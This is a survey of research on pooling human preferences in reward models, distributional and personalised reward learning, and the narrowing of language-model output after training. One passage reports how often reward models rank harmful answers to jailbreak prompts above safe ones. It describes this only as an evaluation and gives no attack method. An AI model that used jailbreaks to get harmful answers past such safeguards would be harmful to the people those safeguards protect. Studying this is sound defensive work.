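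Shirali and colleagues examined how often this could happen with real opinions by estimating utilities from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. For 306 questions (20%), some change in how often each option appears would alter the Borda ranking, and for 136 it would alter the winner. The utilities are rough because the researchers inferred how much each political group valued every option from people's own answers.

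### Learning a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest giving each answer a distribution of scores instead of a single one. In one version of their method, distributional preference learning, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer, and the chance that A beats B is

Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version outputs a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores. A wide distribution is a sign that people disagree about the answer, or that the raters were following different instructions.

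The first test of the distributional models used options from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility equals its position. From 0.8 upwards, its utility is either twice its position or zero, with equal probability, so the average utility still equals the position. An ordinary reward model ranked the options much as the Borda count does, which places the option at 0.9 level with the one at 0.4. The distributional models correctly gave the options above 0.8 a high variance.

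The main experiment used HH-RLHF, a dataset of comparisons between chatbot answers. Raters chose the more helpful answer in half of the pairs and the less harmful one in the other half, but the reward model's input does not include which criterion they used. Siththaranjan and colleagues then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The jailbreak rate is the share of these prompts for which the reward model scores the harmful answer above the safe one.

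| Method | Training comparisons | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Several scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Several scores, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

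The cautious versions score each answer by the 1st percentile of its distribution, which lowers the score of any answer that some raters would strongly reject. All of the improvement came from this scoring rule, since without it the distributional models did worse on jailbreaks than the standard model.

The method detected the mixture of instructions. With the mean-and-variance version, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined.

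Caution makes sense when an answer might be harmful, but it is a poor rule for tastes. If half of all listeners love a song and half hate it, the distribution of its scores is wide and its 1st percentile is low, so a cautious system would drop it. The distribution also doesn't show which listeners love the song and which hate it. And because the formula treats a rater's scores for two answers as independent, it cannot represent that the same listener loves both the song at 2 and the song at 8.

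*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) develops the idea with larger models that assign a probability to each of a fixed set of ratings. It reports accuracy 2.9% to 7.4% higher than earlier reward models, and argues that a distribution with several peaks can capture disagreement between raters. The accuracy figures measure how often the model picks the preferred answer, not how well it captures that disagreement.

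### What anonymous comparisons cannot reveal

Suppose raters split evenly between two answers, A and B. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) point out in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that at least three situations would produce this split. Every rater might choose at random each time, half might always prefer A and half B, or everyone might have no preference and pick one only because the form requires it. A developer should respond differently to each, for example by averaging out the noise, personalising the answers or asking a clearer question. But Saravanan and colleagues prove that no test can distinguish the three if the labels are anonymous forced choices.

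Anonymous comparisons don't reveal average utility either. We would see the same 50.2% as in the 80–20 case if every rater preferred A by 0.006. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can use anonymous comparisons to recover the ranking by average utility for every possible population, and Shirali and colleagues extend this result to a wide range of noisy choice models.

Comparisons among several items contain some evidence of separate groups. Suppose that half the raters give songs A, B and C utilities of 4, 2 and 0, and the other half are indifferent. Across all raters, A beats B 69% of the time, and B beats C equally often. A Bradley–Terry model that matched both figures would have A beat C 83% of the time, but the true figure is 74%, so no single set of scores can reproduce all three. According to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026),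 training then finds the closest Bradley–Terry fit under the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are.

A modeller who assumes exactly two groups can use this misfit to separate them. With n items there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair gives one equation. There are 2n − 1 unknowns: n − 1 score differences for each group, plus the share of people in the first group. Four items give six equations for seven unknowns, which is too few, but five items give ten equations for nine unknowns. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, prove that five items are enough, except in a negligible set of special cases. This does not contradict the impossibility theorems, which need only one population where a method fails. The proof assumes exact probabilities and raters who follow the Bradley–Terry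 model perfectly, so it does not guarantee that a modeller could separate two groups from real data.

### What repeated answers, rankings and names add

The simplest extra information to collect is a second answer from the same person to the same question. In the 80–20 case, two different raters disagree 50% of the time, but a single rater who answers twice gives a different answer only 38% of the time. If everyone had the same 50.2% chance of choosing A, both figures would be 50%. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the difference between these rates is exactly half the variance due to lasting disagreement. People may remember and repeat their first answer, which would make the disagreement look more lasting than it is. Saravanan and colleagues also show that letting raters abstain reveals how many have no preference. They tested both ideas only on simulated data.

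Repeated answers show that people differ but not how strongly they feel. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of answers from the same rater to estimate the variance of people's preferences and correct DPO for it. In their simulation on the circle, the corrected method correctly favoured −10 and 10. At the strength their theory suggests, it would still rank A first in the 80–20 case, because it corrects for how widely preferences vary but not for how lopsided they are.

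If a developer can get an answer from every group on every question, average utility becomes recoverable. Take four members of the 80% majority and one member of the minority. They agree on a choice only 2.3% of the time, but 88% of their unanimous verdicts are for B. When people choose independently, the odds of a unanimous verdict are the product of their individual odds, so the logarithm of those odds is the sum of their preferences:

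4 × 0.5 − 4 = −2

Dividing by five gives the correct average, −0.4, but the method discards nearly all of the data. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three groups, any loss that trains a chatbot directly must ignore every comparison on which the groups disagree if it is to find the best average reliably. Training separate reward models and averaging them would avoid this waste.

A ranking of several items also links comparisons by the same person. For example, half the listeners in one population might rank three songs in the order A, M, B and the other half in the order B, M, A, while in another population all six possible orders are equally common. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, so anonymous pairwise comparisons can't distinguish them. Full rankings can, because everyone in the first population puts M in the middle, compared with only a third of listeners in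 the other.

Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, studied such rankings with the Plackett–Luce model. In this model, a person picks a favourite by the softmax rule, then picks a favourite from what is left, and so on. They proved that rankings of 2k − 1 or fewer items cannot always identify k groups, so identifying two groups requires at least four items.

Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, used rankings of six items to teach robots. They simulated 100 pairs of experts with different goals and collected 15 rankings from each pair without recording which expert gave each ranking. A model with two reward functions became steadily more accurate as it received more rankings. A model with one reward function had about the same typical error throughout, but its average error grew because it learned neither goal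 when the two experts' goals were far apart.

The modeller has to choose the number of reward functions in advance, and longer rankings take raters more time. But rankings can help separate one person's different goals, which sorting the data by person would mix together. Myers and colleagues give the example of a timid driver who becomes more aggressive when in a hurry.

When different people have different goals, recording who made each comparison makes it much easier to find groups with similar goals. *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) computes each item's wins minus losses in each user's comparisons, groups users with similar results, and fits a separate Bradley–Terry model to each group. Some newer reward models learn scores for individual users.

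### Why near-certain preferences are fragile

A reward model also has to predict comparisons that nobody has made. Under the Bradley–Terry model score differences add up, so odds multiply:

odds(A over C) = odds(A over B) × odds(B over C)

where the odds of a chance p are p/(1 − p). Suppose that A beats B 99% of the time and B beats C 1% of the time. The odds of A over C are 99 × 1/99 = 1, a chance of 0.50. If B beats C 2% of the time instead, the odds become 99 × 2/98 ≈ 2.02 and the chance jumps to 0.67. A change of one percentage point in the data has moved the prediction by 17. With moderate preferences this doesn't happen. If A beats B 60% of the time, then raising B's chance against C from 0.40 to 0.41 moves A's chance against C from 0.50 to only 0.51.

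A preference model can predict the chance that A beats C from the chances that A and C each beat B. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, prove that the sensitivity of this prediction to the two known chances has no upper limit as preferences approach certainty. The sensitivity is greatest when A and C both nearly always beat B, or both nearly always lose to it. By their formula, if the two known chances were picked at random, the prediction would change more than twice as fast as one of them in about 7% of cases and more than ten times as fast in 0.3%. Strong preferences may be more common in real data than in random picks, since some answers are obviously bad.

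They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, on artificial comparisons between dogs, cats and birds. The first animal beat the second in 99% of their comparisons. They varied the second animal's share of wins against the third from 0 to 1, and never compared the first with the third. After DPO training, the model's preferences swung from near 0 to near 1 after comparatively small changes in the data. But some of the swings occurred where the theory does not predict them. They also varied the share in steps of 0.05, which is too coarse to test a change from 0.01 to 0.02.

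Pooling raters makes the problem worse, because a near-certain probability may reflect how few raters dissent rather than how strongly anyone prefers the winner. If 1% of raters always choose B over A, the reward gap between A and B cannot exceed ln 99, or about 4.6, however strongly everyone else prefers A. If one more rater in every hundred then dissented on B against C, the predicted result of A against C would change, even if that rater had no opinion about A.

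Xu and Kankanhalli prove that rankings of three or more items are less sensitive than pairs, though they cost more to collect. A developer can also weaken the strongest preferences in the data, but this represents them less accurately. Comparing A with C directly would avoid the problem for that pair.

### Why more data and a better model do not help

Collecting more ratings and narrowing the bandwidth restore a smoothed peak. In the 80–20 case, more data only reduces the uncertainty in the model's ranking. After about 400,000 comparisons of A and B, the pooled share is two standard errors above one half, and the model ranks A higher with high confidence. A more flexible model gives the same result, because the best fit to a share of 0.502 is a gap of 0.006, which even the simplest model can represent. The model also cannot be smoothing across inputs, because every rater compared the same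 two answers.

Limits on the model's form cause a different error. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) recounts proofs that a linear reward model, which scores an answer by a weighted sum of its features, can rank B above A even if everyone prefers A. Pooling raters' preferences cannot cause this error on its own. If every rater ranks A above B, then A has a higher percentile in every rater's list and so a higher Borda count, and a model that can give any answer any score will rank A above B. A more flexible model therefore fixes this error but not the one in the 80–20 case.

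A developer can tell the causes apart by giving the model each rater's identity or group. If its predictions for held-out comparisons improve sharply, the model without this information was averaging over people. If they don't, the cause is more likely to be smoothing, too few dimensions or too little data.

### When pooling works

If everyone has the same preferences and their answers differ only by random error, the Borda ranking is the true ranking, and pooling the answers just reduces noise. Pooling answers from 100 people cuts the standard error to a tenth of one person's.

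Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled ranking can match average utility even when people disagree. Apart from some unusual distributions, it does so if each person's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. The difference between two deviations is then as likely to be positive as negative, so people choose the answer with the higher average more often than not. The 80–20 case does not meet this condition because most people deviate a little in one direction and a few deviate a lot in the other.

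Pooling also works well when preferences are weak compared with the noise in people's choices. For small differences z, the logistic function is almost a straight line, σ(z) ≈ 1/2 + z/4, so the pooled choice probability depends almost entirely on the average preference. If we divide all the preferences in the 80–20 case by five, the majority prefers A by 0.1 and the minority prefers B by 0.8. The pooled chance of choosing A is then 0.482, and the model correctly ranks B first. The guarantee is weaker when people are more consistent, meaning that their choices follow their utilities more closely. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) cites a proof that, in the worst case, the best option's average utility can exceed the Borda winner's by a factor that grows at least in proportion to this consistency.

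Pooling the labels did moderate damage in a more realistic test. Shirali and colleagues relabelled the HH-RLHF answers as if three groups had judged them, one preferring long texts, one short and one medium. An ordinary reward model trained on the pooled labels agreed with the average utility on 89.6% of test pairs, and one trained on unanimous verdicts agreed on 93.9%. For DPO, the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%. Training on unanimous verdicts removed about two-fifths of the reward model's errors, but only about an eighth of DPO's. But the groups were simulated and equally large, so the test did not include a small minority with strong feelings.

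Average utility is also a debatable target. In the Bradley–Terry model, a preference of 4 for B means only that a person chooses B 98% of the time. A careful rater with mild feelings could be as consistent as a passionate one, so a method that recovered the average might give the most weight to the most consistent raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and Shirali and colleagues call the choice of how to combine preferences a social and policy question. The Borda count limits how much any one person's intensity can matter, but raters can still gain by misreporting. Someone who wants A to win can vote against its closest rival in every comparison, even against options they like less.

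How far these defences apply depends on why raters disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sorted disagreements in human-labelled datasets into ten categories and found that most came from causes such as unclear tasks and differences over style, not from simple mistakes. Better instructions may be enough to fix an unclear task, but raters may still disagree about style, such as whether an answer should have two sentences or ten.

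## Does training on preferences narrow what language models write?

When a reward model pools the preferences of people who disagree, its scores may differ only a little from one answer to the next. A chatbot trained on those scores can still end up giving less varied answers, because training pushes it towards the highest score and can turn a small lead in reward into a large lead in probability.

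### From a broad reward to a narrow output

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. The result, the base model, gives some probability to every possible answer. Preference training then looks for a new model that maximises

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ original model)

The second term is a penalty for leaving the original model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and β sets its strength. The best possible new model gives answer y the probability

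π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

where π₀(y) is the answer's original probability, r(y) is its reward and ∝ means "proportional to".

Suppose the original model writes two-sentence and ten-sentence answers equally often, and 60% of raters choose the short answer. The Bradley–Terry reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), so training multiplies the odds of a short answer by 1.5^(1/β). With β = 1, 60% of the answers are short, matching the share of raters who want them. With β = 0.1, 98% of the answers are short, and the other 40% of raters almost never get the length they prefer. According to *The Alignment Tax* (2026), the developers of the open chatbot Zephyr used β = 0.1 in DPO, which has the same optimum.

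The formula also narrows smooth curves. Imagine a model that composes songs, at first spread evenly along the line from 0 to 10. Its reward is the average listener's broad curve around 5. Near the top of a bell with height H and standard deviation s, the trained model's songs have a standard deviation of about

s × √(β / H)

With H = 0.5, s = 2 and β = 0.02, this is 0.4. The songs now cluster more tightly than either peak in the preferences of the listener who loves the genres at 2 and 8, but they cluster around 5, where she likes nothing. The output is too sharply peaked even though the reward was too smooth to match her preferences.

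### When raters prefer familiar text

Output can narrow even if all the raters agree about quality. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters have a typicality bias, a tendency to favour familiar and predictable text. They cite psychological research showing that people like things more after repeated exposure and judge easily read text to be more truthful. Apart from a noise term, their model of the reward is

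r(y) = true quality + α ln π₀(y)

The base model's probability π₀ stands in for familiarity, and α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this reward into the formula for the best model gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^γ × exp(true quality / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, and training raises their original probabilities to the power γ and rescales them. With α = β the power is 2, and probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. With a power of 5 they become 0.92, 0.07 and 0.01, so the third answer almost disappears even though it is as good as the first.

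Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs in which both answers responded to the same prompt and had equal correctness scores, then checked whether the more probable answer was rated more helpful. It tended to be, with an estimated α of 0.57 ± 0.07 using one base model's probabilities and 0.65 ± 0.07 using another's.

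This is good evidence that raters favour probable text, but weaker evidence that they are biased. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and the clearer one may be both more probable and more helpful. The estimates also can't be used directly in the formula for γ, because they use log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) and the formula uses the total for the whole answer.

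### Asking for several answers at once

If training has sharpened the distribution over single jokes, a request for one joke will usually return the same one. In an example from *Verbalized Sampling*, a chatbot was asked five times for a joke about coffee and every time told the one about the coffee that got mugged. Zhang and colleagues instead ask for five answers with their probabilities. They reason that the most typical response to this request is a varied set, which should resemble the base model's distribution.

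They tested the prompt on poems, stories and jokes. The diversity score is 100% minus the average similarity between answers, so higher scores mean more variety:

| Task | One answer per request | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

The prompt roughly doubled diversity for poems and jokes, but more than half of the gain in every task came from asking for a list. Human judges, who rated how much the two answers in a pair differed on a scale from 1 to 4, saw more benefit from the probabilities. Their average for stories was 2.74 with single requests, 2.76 with lists and 3.06 with probabilities. But for jokes, most of the gain again came from the list (1.83, 2.93 and 3.01).

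*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports an outside test in which the method did about as well as a plain request for many answers, or worse. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers to simple questions, its coverage score was 92.8% with the plain request and 87.2% when the same request also asked for probabilities.

Prompts of this kind can't prevent repetition across separate conversations, because each request starts afresh. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, studied this repetition in 44,782 stories by 20 models, which often reused a few character names such as Elara and Elias. Banning the common names mostly moved the repetition to new ones. In a better method, the model wrote each story with blanks for the names, proposed several sets of names with probabilities, and then chose a set with the help of a running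 count of names already used. The chance that two randomly chosen characters shared a name fell from 7.3% to 0.4%. Most of the reduction came before they added the running count, so the models could produce many other names when prompted for them.

### The dispute over the "Artificial Hivemind"

The best-known evidence of narrow output comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues' *Artificial Hivemind* (2025). They collected about 26,000 open-ended questions that people had asked chatbots, chose 100, and gave each one 50 times to more than 70 language models. They then measured the cosine similarity between embeddings of the answers.

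In 79% of model-question pairs, the model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Jiang and colleagues also picked the 50 most similar answers to each question from a pool of 25 models, and on average these came from about eight models. Their main example asked for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional map, the answers formed one large group about rivers and a smaller one about weavers.

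They also collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers. Reward models' scores followed the average human rating less closely when answers were of similar quality or when raters disagreed. The sharpening formula magnifies such errors. If two answers are equally good but the reward model scores one 0.2 higher, training with β = 0.1 makes that answer about seven times as likely relative to the other.

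Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that the similarity figures look high partly because the baseline was too low. Jiang and colleagues used pairs of answers to different questions, which have a median similarity of about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same question share a subject and some vocabulary, so they will be much more similar than that. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8.

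Part of the effect remained under this stricter test. In the original data, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a sampling method intended to add variety, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas.

The metaphor example held up less well. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compared time to, both in 750 new answers from 15 models and in 2,150 of the original project's answers:

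| | New answers | Original project's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mention a river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Mention weaving | 13.6% | 3.3% |

One metaphor, the river, dominated, and the rest were a long tail of rare ones with no large second group. Rivers were therefore even more dominant than the two-group description suggests, though time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics tested. The rare metaphors matter for remedies because they show that the models can produce alternatives without retraining.

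Schaeffer and colleagues tried to bring out these alternatives by rewording the request, such as by telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. Every rewording raised the embedding measures of diversity. Among answers the labelling model could classify, the strongest rewordings lowered the share that used the most common idea from 48% to about 35%. However, the number of different ideas did not rise significantly, and the share of answers the labelling model couldn't classify roughly doubled. Some of the added variety may therefore come from different wording or more obscure answers.

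The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* is more cautious than the wording Schaeffer and colleagues quote. It describes the two groups only as "visually prominent regions" and says that the random pairs are "not a matched baseline". It also presents changes to training as one part of the solution, alongside changes to prompting and sampling.

### Are people any more varied?

People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that usually makes the same comparison might be imitating human writing faithfully. Neither side of the dispute had a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one from paid online workers but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

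Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, used answers that volunteers had written for an open chatbot project. They gave the same 390 prompts, in 13 languages, to 23 open models. The average similarities were:

| Pair of answers | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Same model, asked twice | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

Comparing one model with several people is a little unfair, since one person asked 50 times might be repetitive too. Comparing different models with different people is fairer, and the models were still more alike than the people in 12 of the 13 languages. The exception was Basque, where some small models wrote incoherent text that counted as diverse.

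For repeated answers from one model, Davey and colleagues found the same gap with two other embedding methods and with a count of shared four-character sequences. The models wrote about four times as much as the volunteers, but the gap remained when the researchers cut every answer to 500 characters. However, the human baseline uses only about three answers per prompt, and none of the measures separates ideas from style, so models that share a polished, orderly way of writing would score as similar even if their ideas differed.

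One-word answers avoid the problem of style. In *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026), 105 models answered 96 requests such as "Name a tree", eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers about trees. When asked just to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. For 20 categories, Parikh compared the models' answers with the first example each person listed in an older survey. On average, the most common answer in a category made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the people's. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories.

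In the census, a second peak also nearly disappeared. When asked to name fruits, 14% of people said "orange" first, but only 3 of the models' 828 answers were "orange". Raising probabilities to a power above 1 would have roughly this effect, although the census can't show that this was the cause. The people were mostly American students around 2004 who were listing many examples, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. Countries, where 66% of the people named their own, were one of the two exceptions.

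### Which stage of training removes the variety?

Between pretraining and preference training, developers usually do supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Many also finish with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check. If preference training were the main cause of narrow output, most of the loss of variety should come after supervised fine-tuning.

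Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured diversity at each stage for three versions of the open model Olmo 3. The figures are changes as a share of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks:

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
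| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

Think learned from the written reasoning of only two other models, while Instruct's examples came from a wider range of sources. Both went through the same sequence of training methods, but they lost variety at different stages because their data differed. DPO may have had little effect on Think's variety because little was left by then. RL-Zero shows that reinforcement learning alone does not always narrow a model much, but its rewards were mostly for tasks such as mathematics and code, not for pleasing raters.

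*The Alignment Tax* reached the opposite conclusion from Zephyr. The share of questions on which ten answers all fell into one group was 0% for the base model, 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4.0% after DPO, and the paper calls DPO the primary driver. Its other measure suggests that the two stages contributed almost equally, as the average number of groups among ten answers fell from 9.28 to 8.63 after supervised fine-tuning and to 8.01 after DPO.

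The narrowing may begin even earlier. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that base models already contain the patterns and that later training mainly reveals and strengthens them. They asked the base version of Llama 3.1, which had received no preference training, to complete a metaphor about time, and it produced varied comparisons, including a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same request, 87% of the metaphors were about rivers.

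They also tried to teach the model an unusual metaphor. They fine-tuned it on about a thousand examples, one of which compared time to a sandwich, but that example had no apparent effect, and the model still tended to compare time to a river. By contrast, a single example of the metaphor the model already used most strongly reinforced that metaphor. The model did learn the sandwich metaphor when the data included five to seven copies of it, so fine-tuning can add a new pattern if the data repeat it enough. The experiment covered five topics and one base model, and developers' datasets are far larger.

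Parikh's results fit this account in part. When given a short list of common chatbot answers, base models already ranked the most common one first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Supervised fine-tuning then produced the largest shift in the answers the models generated. In one Olmo model, the share of answers that matched the most common chatbot answer rose from 23% to 54%, and later stages raised it only to 57%. Some of that first increase reflects the model learning to answer questions at all.

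"Serendipity" is harder to explain as a habit from pretraining. The same Olmo base model never chose it in 199 attempts, whereas the fine-tuned version chose it 14% of the time. DPO then reduced the figure to 7%, and reinforcement learning reduced it to 2%. Mozo Quesada and colleagues also cite researchers who traced a recurring story about a man called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

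Supervised fine-tuning does not have to narrow what a model writes. It trains the model to match example answers, so varied examples can in principle produce varied output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that models could be less or more diverse than their target, and that fine-tuning could bring them closer to it in both cases. How much a model narrows also depends on the rest of its training. Parikh compares two DeepSeek models that share a base. One gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories, while the other, which had further training and a new form of reinforcement learning, did so in 7.

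Another difficulty is that the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning often come from other chatbots. Olmo's developers took Think's examples from two reasoning models and many of Instruct's from OpenAI's GPT models, all of which had already been through preference training or reinforcement learning. A loss of variety during supervised fine-tuning could therefore come from an earlier model's preference training, and comparing the stages of one model can't rule this out.

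Some of the lost diversity is also worth losing. Karouzos and colleagues attribute 62% of the fall in diversity on a set of programming tasks to the disappearance of wrong answers, but only 17% on a test of following instructions. In creative writing, Think and Instruct lost 63% of the base model's diversity, yet a language model judge chose their stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all of its diversity but won only about half of its comparisons. A reader who wants one good story is better off with the narrower models, but a reader who prefers a rare kind of story may have to ask for it explicitly.

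## What helps a model learn one person's unusual taste?

A reader who can't describe the rare kind of story they like can't ask for it, so a model has to infer their taste from a few of their choices and from what it knows about other people. Researchers have tried allowing more than one peak in each person's preferences, fitting some parameters to each person, putting examples or a profile in the prompt, and giving extra weight in training to people whose data are especially useful.

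### More than one vector per person

A recommender can give each person several vectors and score a song by whichever matches best:

score = max(u₁ · v, u₂ · v, …)

Suppose songs A and B have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the listener with two peaks loves both but dislikes a blend of them at (0.71, 0.71). If a single vector represented her taste, the blend would outscore both favourites. If she has two vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), each favourite scores 1 and the blend scores 0.71. X-Rec follows the same principle by making several guesses, one of which came close to the next vehicle video.

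Using several vectors also takes fewer dimensions. A single vector needs at least four dimensions to produce two peaks along the line of songs. With two vectors, each with its own added constant, two dimensions are enough, because each vector produces a parabola with its own peak.

A simple way to find the vectors is to assign each liked song to its nearest vector, move each vector to the average of its songs, and repeat. If a person likes songs at 1.8, 2.1, 7.9 and 8.2, two vectors that start at 4 and 6 move to 1.95 and 8.05 after one round.

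The modeller has to choose the number of vectors. Each vector learns from only some of the person's songs, here two out of four. A model with too many vectors will also learn interests the person doesn't have. If someone else in the household uses her account to play a song at 5, a third vector can fit that song.

### Several reward functions and a router

Reward models can have several peaks too. *MiCRo* trains several reward functions at once on comparisons that do not record who made them. For a prompt x, the chance that answer A beats answer B is

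P(A preferred to B) = Σ fₖ(x) × σ(rₖ(A) − rₖ(B))

where rₖ is the k-th reward function and the weights fₖ(x) add up to one. A small network called a router computes the weights from the prompt, so a request for a joke can use a different mix of functions from a request for a proof. A penalty on uneven weights discourages any one function from taking over.

Anonymous comparisons do not show which function suits a particular person, so a second stage trains the router on comparisons that come with a description of what the person wants. For each comparison, the method multiplies every function's weight by exp(−loss/τ) and rescales the weights, where the loss is −ln of the probability the function gave to the person's choice. For example, if two functions start with equal weights and give the choice probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, their new weights with τ = 1 are 0.75 and 0.25. The router then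 learns to predict these weights from the prompt and the description.

The researchers tested the method on two datasets that score answers on named attributes, such as humour or factual accuracy. The router trained on 50 comparisons per attribute:

| Method | HelpSteer2, 5 attributes | RPR, 9 attributes |
|---|---|---|
| One reward function | 76.3% | 65.9% |
| Several functions, fixed weights | 76.0% | 78.4% |
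| Several functions with a router | 78.3% | 82.2% |
| Several functions, weights fitted to 16 test examples per attribute | 78.8% | 89.7% |

The "users" here are attributes, not people, and the description given to the router identifies which attribute matters. The researchers also exaggerated disagreement in the training data by removing every comparison on which all the attributes agreed. When they trained instead on a much larger collection of ordinary comparisons, a single function scored 80.0% on RPR and the routed mixture scored 81.1%.

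### Shared features with personal weights

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, give each person h their own weights on features that everyone shares:

r_h(y) = w_h1 φ₁(y) + w_h2 φ₂(y) + … + w_hd φ_d(y)

The curve of the listener with two peaks has this form. One feature is the bell at 2, the other is the bell at 8, and both of her weights are 1. Someone who loves only the first genre has weights of 1 and 0. Once the model has learned the features, it can reuse the same peaks for every listener and only has to learn how much each listener likes them.

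During training, the model learns the features and the raters' weights together from comparisons labelled with an anonymous number for each rater. For a new person, it keeps the features fixed and fits only that person's weights. This is ordinary logistic regression, which has no poor local solutions.

Barreto and colleagues tested this on artificial raters. They measured 13 features of each text, such as its length and number of adverbs. Each rater either liked or disliked each feature, which gives 8,192 possible raters. The model did not see the 13 features and had to learn its own. With 32 learned features and ten comparisons from a new rater, it predicted about 70% of that rater's other choices.

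Refitting the last layer of an ordinary reward model to the same ten comparisons did not improve on the unadapted model. This is probably because refitting the last layer only reweights features the model already represents, and training on pooled data does little to make it represent a feature that half the raters like and the other half dislike.

The artificial raters also never made mistakes. A model with 32 weights can almost always fit the answers to ten comparisons, even if they are random. Real people make mistakes, so a model would probably need more answers from them.

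Barreto and colleagues also derive a bound on how far the training loss can be from the loss over the whole population. The bound depends on

(W/n + B) / m

where m is the number of raters, n is the number of comparisons from each, W is how much the loss varies within a rater's comparisons, and B is how much it varies between raters. More comparisons per rater reduce only the first term, so for a fixed total the bound is lowest with one comparison from each of many raters. This matters for rare tastes. If 1% of people share a taste, a group of ten raters has only a 10% chance of including one of them, while a group of 1,000 almost certainly does. But one comparison reveals little about a rater's own weights, so in practice a developer may want several from each.

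### A starting point that adapts quickly

A model that starts from good weights needs fewer comparisons from each new person. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, learn the starting weights w₀ by practising on people whose choices they already have. For each person, the model takes one training step on 10% of their comparisons:

w = w₀ − α × (gradient of the loss on those comparisons)

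Here α is the step size. Training then measures the loss on the other 90% and adjusts both w₀ and the shared reward functions to reduce it. This approach, called meta-learning, optimizes for accuracy after adaptation rather than before it.

The method also gives more weight to people it predicts badly. It multiplies a person's loss L by

σ((L − τ) / γ)

where τ is the median loss in the batch and γ is 0.5. Someone whose loss is 0.5 above the median gets a weight of 0.73, and someone 0.5 below it gets 0.27.

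Cai and colleagues tested the method on two datasets of real people's preferences. From PRISM, which contains conversations with chatbots, they used 1,287 users with about six conversations each. The other dataset contains 40 annotators' choices between summaries of Reddit posts. On the same embeddings, the method raised accuracy over a single shared model from 64.4% to 64.9% on PRISM and from 67.8% to 68.8% on the summaries. LoRe, an earlier method that also fits personal weights on shared functions, reached 63.0% on PRISM, below the shared model. It probably fitted some noise because it fitted each person's weights without a good starting point.

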